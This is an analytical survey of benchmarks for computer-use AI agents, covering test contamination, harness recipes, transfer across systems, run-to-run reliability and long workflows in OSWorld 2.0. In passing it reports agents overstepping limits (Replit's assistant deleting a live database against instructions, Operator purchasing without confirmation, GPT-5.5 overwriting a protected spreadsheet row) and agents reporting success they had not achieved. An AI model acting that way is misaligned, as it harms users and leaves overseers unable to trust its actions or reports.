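The best-known retest of high-scoring agents is *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, April 2025). Developers had reported success rates close to 90% on WebVoyager, then the most widely used test on live websites. Xue, Qi and colleagues tested six agents on a new benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on 136 live sites, and people judged every run. OpenAI's Operator completed 61.3% of the tasks and the computer-use version of Claude 3.7 completed 56.3%. The other four agents scored between 28.0% and 30.7%. The best of these four was SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024 and the oldest of the group.

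Xue and colleagues found explanations for this other than training for the test. Easy tasks and lax grading can also produce very high scores. They built a deliberately naive agent that typed a query into Google, opened one of the results and looked for the answer. It solved 51 of 100 sampled WebVoyager tasks, but only 22% of a sample from their own benchmark. WebVoyager's AI grader also tended to accept false claims of success in agents' final answers.

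The naive agent's scores can also be used to roughly match tasks by difficulty. It solved nearly half of the easiest Online-Mind2Web tasks, which take a person five steps or fewer, and about the same share of WebVoyager tasks. Operator completed 83.1% of these easy Online-Mind2Web tasks, so most of its drop from nearly 90% to 61.3% disappears when the tasks are about equally easy. The comparison is limited because it uses only 33 easy tasks and judges difficulty by how often a web search finds the answer. But it suggests that Operator scored high on WebVoyager because the tasks were easy, and gives little support to the idea that Operator was trained for the test.

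Online-Mind2Web also drew most of its tasks from existing datasets. Xue and colleagues took 167 tasks from Mind2Web, a public dataset from 2023, adapted or adopted another 58 from Mind2Web and its successor, and wrote only 75 themselves, so a developer could have trained on many of the instructions. Still, Claude's computer-use agent improved from 29.0% with version 3.5 to 56.3% with version 3.7, and Anthropic released both versions before the benchmark existed.

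*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (October 2025) reported 22 further evaluations on Online-Mind2Web, with newer models in two harnesses. The best result was 42.3%, from GPT-5 in the SeeAct harness. That is almost 12 points more than SeeAct scored in the first study, though websites change and the grading may have differed. It is also well below Operator's earlier result, but neither harness was Operator's, so the lower score doesn't mean that the models had become worse.

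*OpenComputer* (2026) gives stronger reason to suspect that high scores come partly from training for the test, at least for small models. It introduces a benchmark with a wider range of desktop software than OSWorld. GUI-Owl-1.5-8B, a small open model with a reported OSWorld score of 52.3%, completed only 5.7% of the new tasks. EvoCUA-8B, another small model, fell from 46.1% to 10.9%. GPT-5.4 completed 68.3%, compared with the 75.0% OpenAI had reported for it on OSWorld-Verified.

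These unequal drops are more informative than any one of the low scores. If OpenComputer were merely harder, all three agents' scores should have fallen, and weaker agents' scores would probably have fallen more. To estimate how much more, suppose that a task on the new test is like a longer OSWorld task, so that an agent's chance of success is its OSWorld score raised to some power. A power of about 1.3 fits GPT-5.4's two scores, but it would predict about 42% for GUI-Owl-1.5-8B and 36% for EvoCUA-8B, far above what they achieved.

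The calculation is too simple to prove that the small models were trained for OSWorld. A small model may also do worse in other software because it depends more on a familiar prompt and harness, or because it lacks the general knowledge needed to use unfamiliar programs. The cause matters little to a buyer, because these two models' OSWorld scores poorly predicted their performance in other software.

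### What recipes add on a Mac

*MacAgentBench* (Fu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest measurements of how much recipes help. It has 676 tasks in 25 macOS applications and compares three harnesses running the same models. The plain agent has only screenshots, mouse and keyboard. AgentS3 divides the work between several roles, such as planning and checking, and can run code. OpenClaw, a popular harness that people install on their own machines, can also run code and comes with a large library of recipes, which it calls skills.

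Claude Opus 4.6 completed 39.2% of all tasks as a plain agent, 66.9% in AgentS3 and 73.7% in OpenClaw. Fu and colleagues then separated the tasks that clearly matched one of OpenClaw's recipes from those that clearly didn't.

| Model and harness | Tasks with a matching recipe | Tasks without one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, plain agent | 55.9% | 16.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, AgentS3 | 84.3% | 48.8% |
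| Claude Opus 4.6, OpenClaw | 89.4% | 45.6% |
| GPT-5.4, plain agent | 67.6% | 45.6% |
| GPT-5.4, AgentS3 | 72.6% | 41.9% |
| GPT-5.4, OpenClaw | 77.9% | 33.8% |

On tasks without a recipe, Claude in OpenClaw lost its lead over AgentS3 and trailed it by about three points. It still beat the plain agent by 29.4 points, not much less than its 33.5-point lead on tasks with a recipe. Help Net Security's *macOS is becoming a proving ground for AI agents*, a press account of the study, states that OpenClaw lost its edge completely on tasks without a recipe, but for Claude this is true only of the edge over AgentS3.

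Five of the eight models tested in all three harnesses scored lower in OpenClaw than in the plain agent on tasks without a recipe. One of them, GPT-5.4, scored almost 12 points lower. But two of the five were small InternVL models that scored zero on every task in OpenClaw because they couldn't write commands in the format it requires, and a third scored less than a point lower.

The fall from 89.4% to 45.6% also doesn't measure the value of recipes, because the plain agent, which had no recipes, did far better on the first group of tasks too. Those tasks must have been easier for it. The comparison with AgentS3 is more useful because both harnesses can run code. Relative to AgentS3, OpenClaw did about 8 points better with Claude when a recipe was available than when it wasn't, and about 13 points better with GPT-5.4, which is a reasonable rough estimate of what the recipes added. Most of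 Claude's lead over the plain agent must have come from something else, probably the ability to run code.

These recipes all ship with the standard OpenClaw download, so they weren't written for the benchmark. But 15 of the 25 applications in the test have a recipe, including obscure tools such as SongSee, which draws pictures of sound files, and GifGrep, which searches for animated images. The overlap suggests that the test's builders chose many of their programs with OpenClaw in mind. The overall score of 73.7% therefore reflects a mix of tasks that suits the harness. Users may get results as good or better with notes, reminders and GitHub issues, but should expect worse with a specialised accounting program.

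The grading may also slightly favour the leading combination. As a final check, the builders ran the whole benchmark with Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw and read the log for every task to make sure that the graders had judged correctly. A grader that passed this thorough check could still reject an unusual but correct solution from a different agent.

Fu and colleagues also report results for four attempts per task. In OpenClaw, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 73.7% of single attempts, at least one of four attempts on 85.2% of tasks, and all four on 58.6%. GPT-5.4's figures in the same harness were 60.7%, 82.8% and 38.5%. The two models solved nearly the same share of tasks at least once, but Claude was much more consistent. If Claude's chance of passing had been 73.7% on every task, it would have passed all four attempts on only about 30% of tasks, so its failures must have been concentrated on particular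 tasks.

These four attempts were probably four variants of the same task rather than exact repetitions. The 676 tasks come from 169 originals, each in four variants with different wording and details such as names and dates, and every four-attempt figure in the results corresponds to a whole number of tasks out of 169 (58.6%, for example, is 99 out of 169). An agent that passed three variants may have failed the other by chance, or because of a new phrase or file name.

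### Evidence that gains carry over

Training on one operating system can help an agent on another, which would not happen if agents learned only the test. Epoch AI cites an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which a model trained on data from two operating systems did better on the first than a model trained on data from the first alone. But the transfer was incomplete, because a model trained only on one system did worse on the other than a model trained directly on the other.

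*ComputerSD* provides similar evidence. It compares a new training method, which gives the agent feedback during a task, with a standard method that uses only the final result. Both methods trained agents on OSWorld-Verified, which runs on Linux. With one model, the new method was 5.9 points better on OSWorld categories that the agent had not practised and 1.2 points better on a separate Windows benchmark. With another model, the advantages were 5.2 and 3.6 points. Better training on Linux thus helped a little on Windows, but less than on unfamiliar Linux tasks. The two tests may differ in difficulty, so we can't use these numbers to calculate exactly how much of a high score comes from training for the test.

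Some component skills seem to carry over to other kinds of software. *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations* (2025) describes a model that finds a given button or icon on the screen. The researchers trained it mainly on desktop software and found that it also did well on mobile and web screens, although they suggest adding training data from both to improve it further. Finding a button is only part of a task, however, because the agent must also know which button it needs.

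*OS-Omni* (2026) tests whole workflows on desktops, phones and the web, and compares models' scores with people's. All three frontier models tested beat the human testers on Linux, but the best result was 25.6 points below the human score on macOS and 33.5 points below it on iOS. The human scores are a rough control for difficulty, since people should also do worse on harder tasks. By that standard, the agents' skill on Linux has not fully carried over to Apple's systems. But many people know Macs and iPhones better than Linux, so the gap may partly reflect the testers' familiarity with Apple's systems rather than a weakness of the agents.

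Improvement on many tests at once is the best evidence that a gain isn't purely specific to one test. In *Qwen-CUA*, the agent did better than Qwen3.7 on all eight benchmarks used to compare them. Seven are listed here, with GPT-5.5's scores for comparison.

| Benchmark | Kind of work | Qwen3.7 | Qwen-CUA | Gain in points | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | Linux desktop | 73.3 | 86.2 | 12.9 | 78.7 |
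| WebArena | Self-hosted websites | 46.2 | 64.2 | 18.0 | 68.9 |
| MacAgentBench | macOS applications | 57.1 | 69.2 | 12.1 | 66.7 |
| ScienceBoard | Research software | 35.5 | 64.5 | 29.0 | 65.1 |
| Gym-Anything (average score with partial credit) | 97 software environments | 33.1 | 46.3 | 13.2 | 45.6 |
| MyPCBench | One invented user's files and accounts | 51.6 | 58.7 | 7.1 | 47.3 |
| RedTeamCUA | Tasks with hostile instructions on the screen | 70.5 | 74.0 | 3.5 | 75.7 |

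The gain on OSWorld-Verified is in the middle of the list, below the gains on ScienceBoard and WebArena. Leaked OSWorld tasks could not produce this pattern, so the training must have taught the agent something it can use in many programs.

The seven gains do not measure transfer exactly, because the tests differ in difficulty. They are also less independent than they look, because the practice software included scientific programs and the teams followed Gym-Anything's approach when adding new applications, which may have prepared the agent for several of the tests at once. In the tests they ran themselves, the teams used Qwen3.7 without its extended reasoning mode, which may have made the improvement look bigger. But an agent that has practised for seven very different tests has trained broadly, so its scores are more informative than those of an agent trained for only one.

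The table also shows that a lead on OSWorld is a poor guide to performance on other work. Qwen-CUA leads GPT-5.5 by 7.5 points on OSWorld-Verified, 2.5 points on macOS and less than one point on Gym-Anything, but trails it by almost five points on WebArena. On MyPCBench it leads by more than 11 points, so its advantage does not always shrink outside OSWorld. Someone choosing between the two would do better to look at the benchmark closest to their own work.

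Broader practice also appears to help more than practice on OSWorld alone. *SoftwareGym* (2026) compares models trained on different material by testing them on tasks in 12 kinds of software, such as mail, music and video programs. Training on artificially generated software gave an average score of 26.7 over three runs, and training on OSWorld data gave 20.8. Training on both gave 35.0 in a single run, higher than any of the other six runs. Scores varied by more than five points between runs with the same training, so the advantage of generated software over OSWorld data is less certain than the averages suggest.

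Improvements to the harness can carry over too. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) divided the work between a manager that picks the next subtask, an executor that does it and an auditor that independently checks the result. With the same model, Qwen 3.7-Plus, this raised the success rate on WeaveBench, which mixes clicking with typed commands, from 51.8% to 80.7%, and the score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, from 69.7% to 77.2%. A harness tuned to the peculiarities of one benchmark would probably not help this much on another.

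Gains carry over more easily to a second benchmark than to a user's own computer. *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (2025) describes a harness that makes several attempts at a task and uses a judge to choose the best one. Making three attempts raised scores by 6.4 points on a Windows benchmark and 3.5 on an Android one. But every attempt must start from the same state, which is easy to arrange on a virtual machine. On a user's live desktop, parallel attempts could interfere with each other, and an email sent during one attempt stays sent even if the judge chooses another.

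## Whether an agent that succeeds once succeeds again

An agent may complete a task once and fail the identical task later, even in familiar software. To test whether success repeats, researchers give an agent the same task several times and compare the results.

### Counting repeated attempts

Two measures summarise such tests. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all *k* succeed. If an agent completes a task with probability *p* and the runs are independent, then for that task

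pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ  and  pass^k = *p*ᵏ.

A benchmark's pass@k or pass^k is the average over its tasks. When *k* is 1, both equal the ordinary success rate. As *k* grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls.

Testers don't know *p*, so they have to estimate both measures from *n* runs, of which *c* succeeded. Simply replacing *p* with *c*/*n* gives a pass^k that is too high on average. The usual estimator instead considers every possible group of *k* runs among the *n* and calculates the share of groups in which all runs succeeded:

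pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)  and  pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*).

C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*, and is zero if *b* is larger than *a*. Suppose four of five runs succeed. Six of the ten possible pairs of runs contain only successes, so pass^2 is 0.6. Squaring 4/5 would give 0.64. Every pair contains at least one success, so pass@2 is 1.

The two agents from the beginning both average 80%, but that score doesn't show how consistently each one completes a given task. One has a 0.8 chance of success on every task, so if it runs a task four times, it succeeds every time in only 41% of cases (0.8⁴) and at least once in 99.8%. The other always completes the same 80% of tasks and never completes the rest, so both of its figures are 80% for any number of runs.

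Users need to know whether their agent fails by chance or always fails the same tasks, because a second attempt usually fixes a chance failure, if someone notices it, but never helps with a task the agent always fails.

### Ten runs of the same task

Real agents fall between these extremes. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5 in the Agent S3 harness ten times on each OSWorld task. It completed about 78% of the tasks at least once but only about 36% all ten times, so on about 42% it succeeded in some runs and failed in others.

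The failures are concentrated on certain tasks, however. In the paper's three-run tests, the same agent succeeded in 57.6% of runs. If it had that chance of success on every task, it would have completed fewer than 1% of them ten times in a row. If its average over the ten runs was similar, a user who saw it complete a randomly chosen task once would have a roughly 62% chance of seeing it succeed on that task nine more times in a row.

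The number of runs matters when comparing figures like these. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-HARVEST*, ran six agents three times each on OSWorld-Verified and found that each agent succeeded in some runs and failed in others on between 11.8% and 20.4% of tasks. The figure for GPT-5 in Agent S3 was 12.4%, much less than the 42% above. The tests differ because Yang, Qu and colleagues allowed only 15 steps, but three runs also miss many occasional failures. An agent with a 90% chance of completing a task on each run has a 73% chance of completing it in all three runs, but only a 35% chance of completing it in all ten.

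### The search for a cause

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues then changed one thing at a time to try to find out why results vary. They ran each task three times under the old and new conditions and counted it as reliably solved if all three runs succeeded.

Chance alone will move many tasks in or out of this group. An agent with an 80% chance on a task completes it three times in a row about half the time, so the task will change status between two identical tests about half the time too. The researchers therefore used McNemar's test, which ignores the tasks that kept their status and looks at those that changed. If *g* tasks became reliably solved and *l* tasks stopped being so, the test statistic is

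χ² = (*g* − *l*)² / (*g* + *l*).

If the new condition makes no difference, an agent should gain about as many tasks as it loses, and the statistic will exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. If the agent gains 10 tasks and loses 30, the statistic is (10 − 30)²/(10 + 30), or 10, which chance would rarely produce. If it gains 100 and loses 120, the net loss is also 20 tasks, but the statistic is only about 1.8, which could easily be due to chance.

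The most obvious possible cause of inconsistent results is randomness in the AI model, which normally chooses each piece of text partly by chance. The researchers removed this randomness from three small open models by making them always choose the most likely continuation. They also made sure the models' calculations did not depend on what other requests the server was handling. In a further test, they had each model write a plan from the instruction and the first screenshot, then follow the same plan in every run.

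| Model | Usual settings | Randomness removed | Randomness removed and plan fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCUA | 12.5% | 18.0% | 18.8% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 15.2% | 20.5% | 16.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B in Agent S3 | 22.2% | 16.6% | 21.9% |

*Share of OSWorld tasks completed in all three runs*

Removing randomness helped two models and hurt the third, and all three changes were significant under McNemar's test. None of the models became fully consistent. Qwen still succeeded in 29.3% of runs but completed only 16.6% of tasks in all three runs. These two figures would be equal if the model's own randomness were the only cause of inconsistency, because each task would now either always succeed or always fail.

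Fixing the plan brought Qwen back to about where it had started, made little difference to OpenCUA and removed most of UI-TARS's improvement. The paper reports that UI-TARS still had a significant net gain of 14 tasks over its usual settings. This is hard to reconcile with the rates, since a rise from 15.2% to 16.9% is only about six tasks out of 361.

Some of the remaining variation comes from the computer. Yang and colleagues point out that a virtual machine never looks exactly the same twice, even after a clean reset. The clock shows a different time, notifications appear, and a web page loads a little faster or slower. Each screenshot influences the agent's next action, so a small difference can grow. In one of their examples, two runs were identical for four steps, diverged at the fifth and ended with opposite results.

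Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested this sensitivity directly with two altered desktops. One had a larger cursor, the dock of program icons at the bottom, a different icon style and Tokyo time. The other had a different wallpaper, a smaller cursor, the dock on the right, another icon style and London time. They compared three runs on the normal desktop with one run on each of the three desktops.

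After changes to the desktop that the researchers describe as purely cosmetic, the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed in all three runs fell from 61.2% to 55.7%. This was a significant net loss of 20 tasks, or about one in eleven of those it had completed every time. GPT-5's share fell from 45.4% to 41.6%, which was not significant, and Kimi K2.5's barely changed (35.7% to 35.5%). A person would hardly notice most of the changes, though moving the dock also changes where an agent has to click.

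Agents also choose different methods from run to run, and some methods fail more easily than others. *Capable but Unreliable (2026)* compares successful and failed runs for 11 model families. When a model solved a task only some of the time, its runs on that task differed most in how closely they followed the sequence of tools typical of successful runs. Failed runs tended to drift from this sequence gradually rather than go wrong at one early step.

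This suggests giving agents a plan based on experience. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues compared successful and failed runs of a task, had a model extract advice and a plan from them, and gave these to the agent for its next three runs. After two rounds, the share of tasks GPT-5 completed every time had risen from 57.6% to 65.1%, and Kimi's from 38.2% to 42.4%. Claude's fell from 67.3% to 63.2% after the first round, then rose to 66.2% after the second. The researchers suspect that Claude often works by running code, and that the model writing the advice missed changes that did not appear on screen.

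These starting figures are higher than the earlier ones because the agents now had more explicit instructions, which had already made all three models more reliable. The method used OSWorld's graders to tell which runs had succeeded. Users have no such grader, so they would have to judge the earlier runs themselves or trust a model to do it.

### Whether reliability keeps pace with average success

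*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), the most extensive study of how reliability has changed over time, finds little progress. It tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks, τ-bench, where agents deal with simulated airline customers, and GAIA, where they answer research questions that require browsing, using files and reasoning in several steps. Each model attempted every task five times.

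Rabanser and colleagues' overall reliability score combines consistency across runs, robustness to faults and rephrased requests, and how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. Over 24 months, this score improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, while average success rose much more. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. They suggest that a large model can solve a task in more ways and therefore varies more between runs.

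But their measure of consistency answers a different question from pass^k. If *p̂* is the share of runs in which an agent completes a task, the task's consistency score is

(2*p̂* − 1)².

This score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails at a task, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Of the two agents that average 80%, the one with an 80% chance on every task scores 0.36. The other scores 1 because it always succeeds on some tasks and always fails on the rest. An agent that fails every task also scores 1.

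A flat consistency score can hide a big improvement for users. On the airline tasks, Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* results page lists an average success rate of 20.5% and a consistency score of 0.761 for this early-2024 model. Princeton's *GPT-5.2* page lists 60.3% and 0.795. The older model's consistency must have come largely from repeatedly failing the same tasks, while the newer one was about as predictable and succeeded about three times as often. Rabanser and colleagues deliberately separate consistency from ability. Their results support the claim that agents have become only slightly more predictable, but they do not show that the number of tasks an agent can complete every time has stayed the same.

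These figures also come from few tasks. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because an earlier review had found errors in the other 24. The agents in both benchmarks also worked mainly through software tools instead of clicking through a desktop.

For computer-use agents, the share of tasks completed on every attempt rises with the average success rate. The table includes RoTS-32B, a small model from *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). It also includes GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, which *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested on 50 OSWorld tasks.

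| Agent | Runs per task | Average success | Success in every run | Chance that all other runs succeed after one success | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoTS-32B | 4 | 47.4% | 33.8% | 71% | Bu and colleagues |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 70% | Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues |
| GPT-5 in Agent S3 | 3 | 57.6% | 45.4% | 79% | Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 70.2% | 61.2% | 87% | Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues |
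| GPT-6 Astra, low effort | 5 | 87.2% | 84.0% (calculated) | 96% | Aggarwal and colleagues |

The fifth column is the fourth divided by the third. If someone sees GPT-5 complete a randomly chosen OSWorld task, there is a 79% chance that the next two runs will succeed too. For Astra, there is a 96% chance that the next four will.

Astra completed 42 of the 50 tasks in all five runs. Aggarwal and colleagues do not report this number, but it follows from their other figures. Astra succeeded in 218 of 250 runs and completed 44 tasks at least once. The six tasks it never completed account for 30 of its 32 failures. Its pass@2 was 88%, the same as its pass@5, so Astra failed none of those 44 tasks more than once. The other two failures must therefore have been on different tasks, which leaves 42 with no failures.

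A high average success rate does not guarantee that an agent will repeat a success on the same task. If Astra's 32 failures had each been on a different task, it would have completed only 18 tasks every time, with the same average. Astra's actual results are much closer to those of an agent that always fails the same tasks than to those of one that fails at random.

When Aggarwal and colleagues gave Astra a faster connection to the virtual machine, it completed 40 tasks in all five runs, by the same kind of calculation. A difference of two tasks may well be chance. But they also saw speed cause trouble in one run, when Astra opened a "Save As" window and received a screenshot taken before the window had appeared.

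This is the best available evidence that the newest agents have become reliable as well as capable, but it covers one model on 50 tasks, which the researchers chose because agents' average scores on them match those on a larger set. Five runs would also miss many rare failures, since an agent that fails a task one time in 20 will succeed in all five runs 77% of the time.

Agents may also become inconsistent again on harder tasks. In *ORAgentBench (2026)*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro attempted 107 planning and optimisation problems three times each in a coding harness. It solved 47 of them at least once but only 14 all three times. After one success, the chance that the other two runs would also succeed was between 39% and 56%, depending on how many of the other 33 problems it solved twice rather than once. These tasks did not involve operating a desktop, but they show that a recent model can still be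 very inconsistent on difficult work.

### Whether retries and checks solve the problem

Developers can reply that nobody has to accept an agent's first attempt. *The Six Sigma Agent (2026)* argues that better models don't formally guarantee reliability, and proposes dividing work into steps and relying on agreement between repeated executions. If each answer independently has a 0.8 chance of being right, the majority of five answers will be right about 94% of the time. On this view, single-run reliability is only one part of the design, and a cheap agent could be a better buy than an expensive one even if it needs a second attempt.

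Retrying works well when failures are due to bad luck, but much less well when an agent repeatedly fails the same tasks. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues let agents retry a failed task up to five times, telling them after each failure only that the task was not complete. GPT-5's average success rose from 57.6% to 64.5%. If every attempt at every task had an independent 57.6% chance of success, six attempts would have raised the average above 99%.

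Retries made the agents more reliable. The share of tasks completed in all three repetitions, each with its own retries, rose from 45.4% to 55.7% for GPT-5, from 61.2% to 66.8% for Claude and from 35.7% to 49.6% for Kimi. But the agents retried only when OSWorld's grader had marked an attempt as failed. Ordinary use has no such grader, so the agent, another model or the user has to notice the failure.

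How much retries help depends on how good that check is. Suppose an agent has an independent chance *p* of success at each attempt, and a checker catches a share *q* of failures and never rejects a success. If the agent keeps trying until the checker accepts a result, the chance that the accepted result is right is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)).

If an agent succeeds on 80% of attempts and retries whenever a checker rejects its result, a perfect checker ensures that all accepted results are correct. If the checker catches only half of the failures, 89% of accepted results are correct, and more than one in ten is wrong. If it catches none, the share that is correct stays at 80%.

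Agents often miss their own mistakes. Bu and colleagues took failed runs, found the step that caused each failure and recreated the situation on a fresh machine. They then let an agent take over, either immediately after the mistake or one, three or five steps later. Among agents with reported figures, the share of mistakes noticed when they took over ranged from 5.9% for a small open model to 65.4% for Qwen3-VL-Plus. GPT-5.1 noticed 33.9%. Newer models may do better, but nobody has published comparable figures for the leading agents of late 2026.

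Recovery is harder when it starts later. Qwen3-VL-Plus completed 55.1% of the tasks when it took over immediately after the mistake, but only 33.5% when it took over five steps later. By then the screen is further from where it should be, and the agent has a misleading record of what has happened so far.

The agent's final report is not a reliable check either. Yang and colleagues describe agents that clicked "Save" and reported success while a dialog was still open, so the file had not been saved. A checker that reads only the agent's report will miss this error. Opening the file will catch it, but a user who has to open every file loses some of the time the agent was meant to save.

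Some errors also can't be fixed by the time anyone finds them. If an agent pays the wrong supplier, a second attempt may pay the right one, but the first payment has still gone out. If a payment succeeds but the checker mistakenly reports a failure, trying again pays the same invoice twice. Voting has a similar limit, because five agents can safely compare draft payments but can't all send them. The vote has to come before the irreversible step, so the software must be able to identify that step.

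Such errors have already happened outside benchmarks. Rabanser and colleagues cite Replit's AI coding assistant, which deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator, which made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Two cases can't establish how often such errors occur, but another attempt would not have undone either one.

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that the more an agent does on its own, the more reliable it has to be. They observe that programmers widely use coding assistants that make mistakes, because a person reviews the code before it takes effect. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services (2026)* proposes a testing procedure for financial firms. Firms would set minimum results before testing begins, repeat the tests, and add runs where results vary or mistakes would be costly. They would also report error severity and recovery success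 separately, so that a good average could not hide a rare but expensive failure.

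## Whether skill on short tasks carries over to long work and changed screens

Repeating a task keeps its length and screen the same. The median OSWorld task takes a person about two minutes, and the desktop is always Ubuntu. Someone who wants to hand over an afternoon of paperwork needs the skill to carry over to longer tasks, and someone who works on another system needs it to carry over to different screens. The fourth premise was that it carries over in both ways.

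### Workflows that take people hours

In June 2026, XLANG Lab and its collaborators released OSWorld 2.0 to test long work, with 108 workflows ranging from visa applications to video editing. The median workflow takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, roughly 48 times as long as an original OSWorld task. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls (single requests to the harness, such as a click or a typed command) per workflow, compared with about 30 on the original test.

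The builders designed each long workflow as a series of steps that depend on one another, often across several programs, rather than a string of unrelated chores. The desktop connects to 31 websites that testers host themselves, including an email service, a bank and a team chat. The files, accounts and old messages in a task are consistent with one another, so the amount on a receipt can be traced to a charge in the bank account.

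In ten of the tasks, the situation changes while the agent is working, for example when a chat message arrives with a new rule. Six tasks test whether the agent asks the user for information it cannot find itself. An AI model plays the user and answers only from facts the builders gave it.

Graders inspect the final state of the machine and award marks for an average of 27 checkpoints per task. Scripts award most of the marks, and an AI model awards about 12%. Two people completed every task during quality control, which confirmed that the tasks are possible.

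### An expense claim

In one task, the agent has to file an expense claim. It starts with the reimbursement guide open and has to find the right account codes and the rules for uploading documents, then fill in the claim in ExpenseFlow, an old-fashioned portal.

The receipts and electronic tickets for the expense claim are in the user's email, and the travel charges are in the bank account. Some receipts are cluttered, so the agent has to work out which amount to claim. The form also requires employee details that are missing from the instruction and appear only in an earlier expense report.

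While the agent is working, an email arrives that changes what it should do, so it has to revisit its earlier decisions. It also has to notice an inconsistency in the evidence that only the user can clear up. Finally, it attaches the supporting documents, reviews the form and submits it.

Claude Opus 4.7 kept much of the evidence across this long series of screens, but it had lost the exact details of the daily allowance and the attachments by the time it submitted the claim. A run like this can earn many of the marks even though an accounts department might well send the claim back.

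### Full completion and partial scores

At launch, Claude Opus 4.8 was the best agent, completing 20.6% of the workflows with a partial score of 54.8%. GPT-5.5 completed 13.0%, with a partial score of 49.5%. Both could make several tool calls in one step and had up to 500 steps per task. GPT-5.5 completed about the same share with limits of 150, 300 and 500 steps, so running out of steps was not its main problem. Opus 4.8's runs cost about $72 per task and GPT-5.5's about $26.

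An agent's average score on the tasks it didn't finish shows how far it got on them. This average is (*P* − *F*)/(1 − *F*), where *P* is the partial score and *F* is the full completion rate. For Opus 4.8, it is (0.548 − 0.206)/(1 − 0.206), or about 43%.

Scores have risen a great deal since June. The table combines the launch results, a leaderboard for the benchmark reproduced on Snorkel AI's *Computer Use* page, and later figures from other sources.

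| System | Full completion | Partial score | Source and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | *OSWORLD 2.0*, one call per step |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | *OSWORLD 2.0* |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | *OSWORLD 2.0* |
| Qwen-CUA-Max | 21.2% | 53.3% | *Qwen-CUA*, developer's own result |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% | Snorkel AI |
| Simular Sai | 28.3% | 73.0% | Steel.dev, self-reported |
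| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39.3% | 69.6% | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Steel.dev, self-reported, with modified tasks and grading |
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.3% | 77.7% | Snorkel AI |
| GPT-6 Astra | not listed | 72.6% | Steel.dev, self-reported, offline subset |

GPT-6 Astra's 72.6% is a partial score and covers only the offline subset, which has 82 of the 108 tasks according to *RSIAgent* (2026), a study of agents that explore new software on their own. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as state-of-the-art on computer use, but the 72.6% doesn't show that it completes more than three times as many tasks as Opus 4.8, whose 20.6% is a completion rate. Sai has almost the same partial score as Astra and completes 28% of the tasks, while Muse Spark has a slightly lower one and completes 39%. Astra's completion rate could be in that range or outside it. Epoch AI's chart of the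 benchmark uses full completion, which avoids confusing the two measures.

Opus 5's 44.3% also needs some caution, because the leaderboard has a second entry for the same model, with the same effort setting and tools, at only 31.4%. The two runs may have had different step limits or used different releases of the tasks. With 108 tasks, the higher result is too far above Opus 4.8's 20.6% to be due to chance, but chance could just about explain the 11-point gap between the lower result and Opus 4.8's.

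The newest agents may do better still. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a different test of professional work that also gives partial credit.

Low completion rates at launch don't show that gains on short tasks failed to carry over, because the newer Opus 4.8 did better than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on both short and long tasks. With one call per step, Sonnet 4.6 completed 8.3% of the long tasks in OSWorld 2.0 and Opus 4.8 completed 18.5%, a gain of about ten points. On the shorter tasks in OSWorld-Verified, the gain was between 5 and 11 points, depending on which of Sonnet 4.6's two published scores is used.

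### What goes wrong over hundreds of steps

According to *OSWORLD 2.0*, the agents could generally click, type and write code well enough, but they lost track of the overall task. In one purchasing task, a chat message overrode an earlier rule while the agent was reading another request, and a later message changed the budget and the permitted suppliers again. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying code and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the approved purchases. Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet intact but missed one of the approvals.

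Agents also forget what they read early on. These agents often had only a compressed record of their own reasoning, which left out exact details. When they had never been given the information they needed, weaker agents sometimes guessed. In a visa-related task, some submitted an incomplete application without asking the user for the missing financial evidence.

Some failures came from the delay between looking and acting. On a travel booking site, an advertisement moved around the screen while the agent decided what to do. The agent clicked where it had seen the close button, but the button had already moved. Other failures came on tasks that required specialist knowledge. Agents given an engineering drawing of a support bracket built a convincing 3D model with the wrong geometry.

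Less than 7% of the agents' activity went to recovering from mistakes and repairing them. This agrees with the audit by Dong and colleagues, in which failures to check results or react to them were the largest group of genuine failures on shorter tasks.

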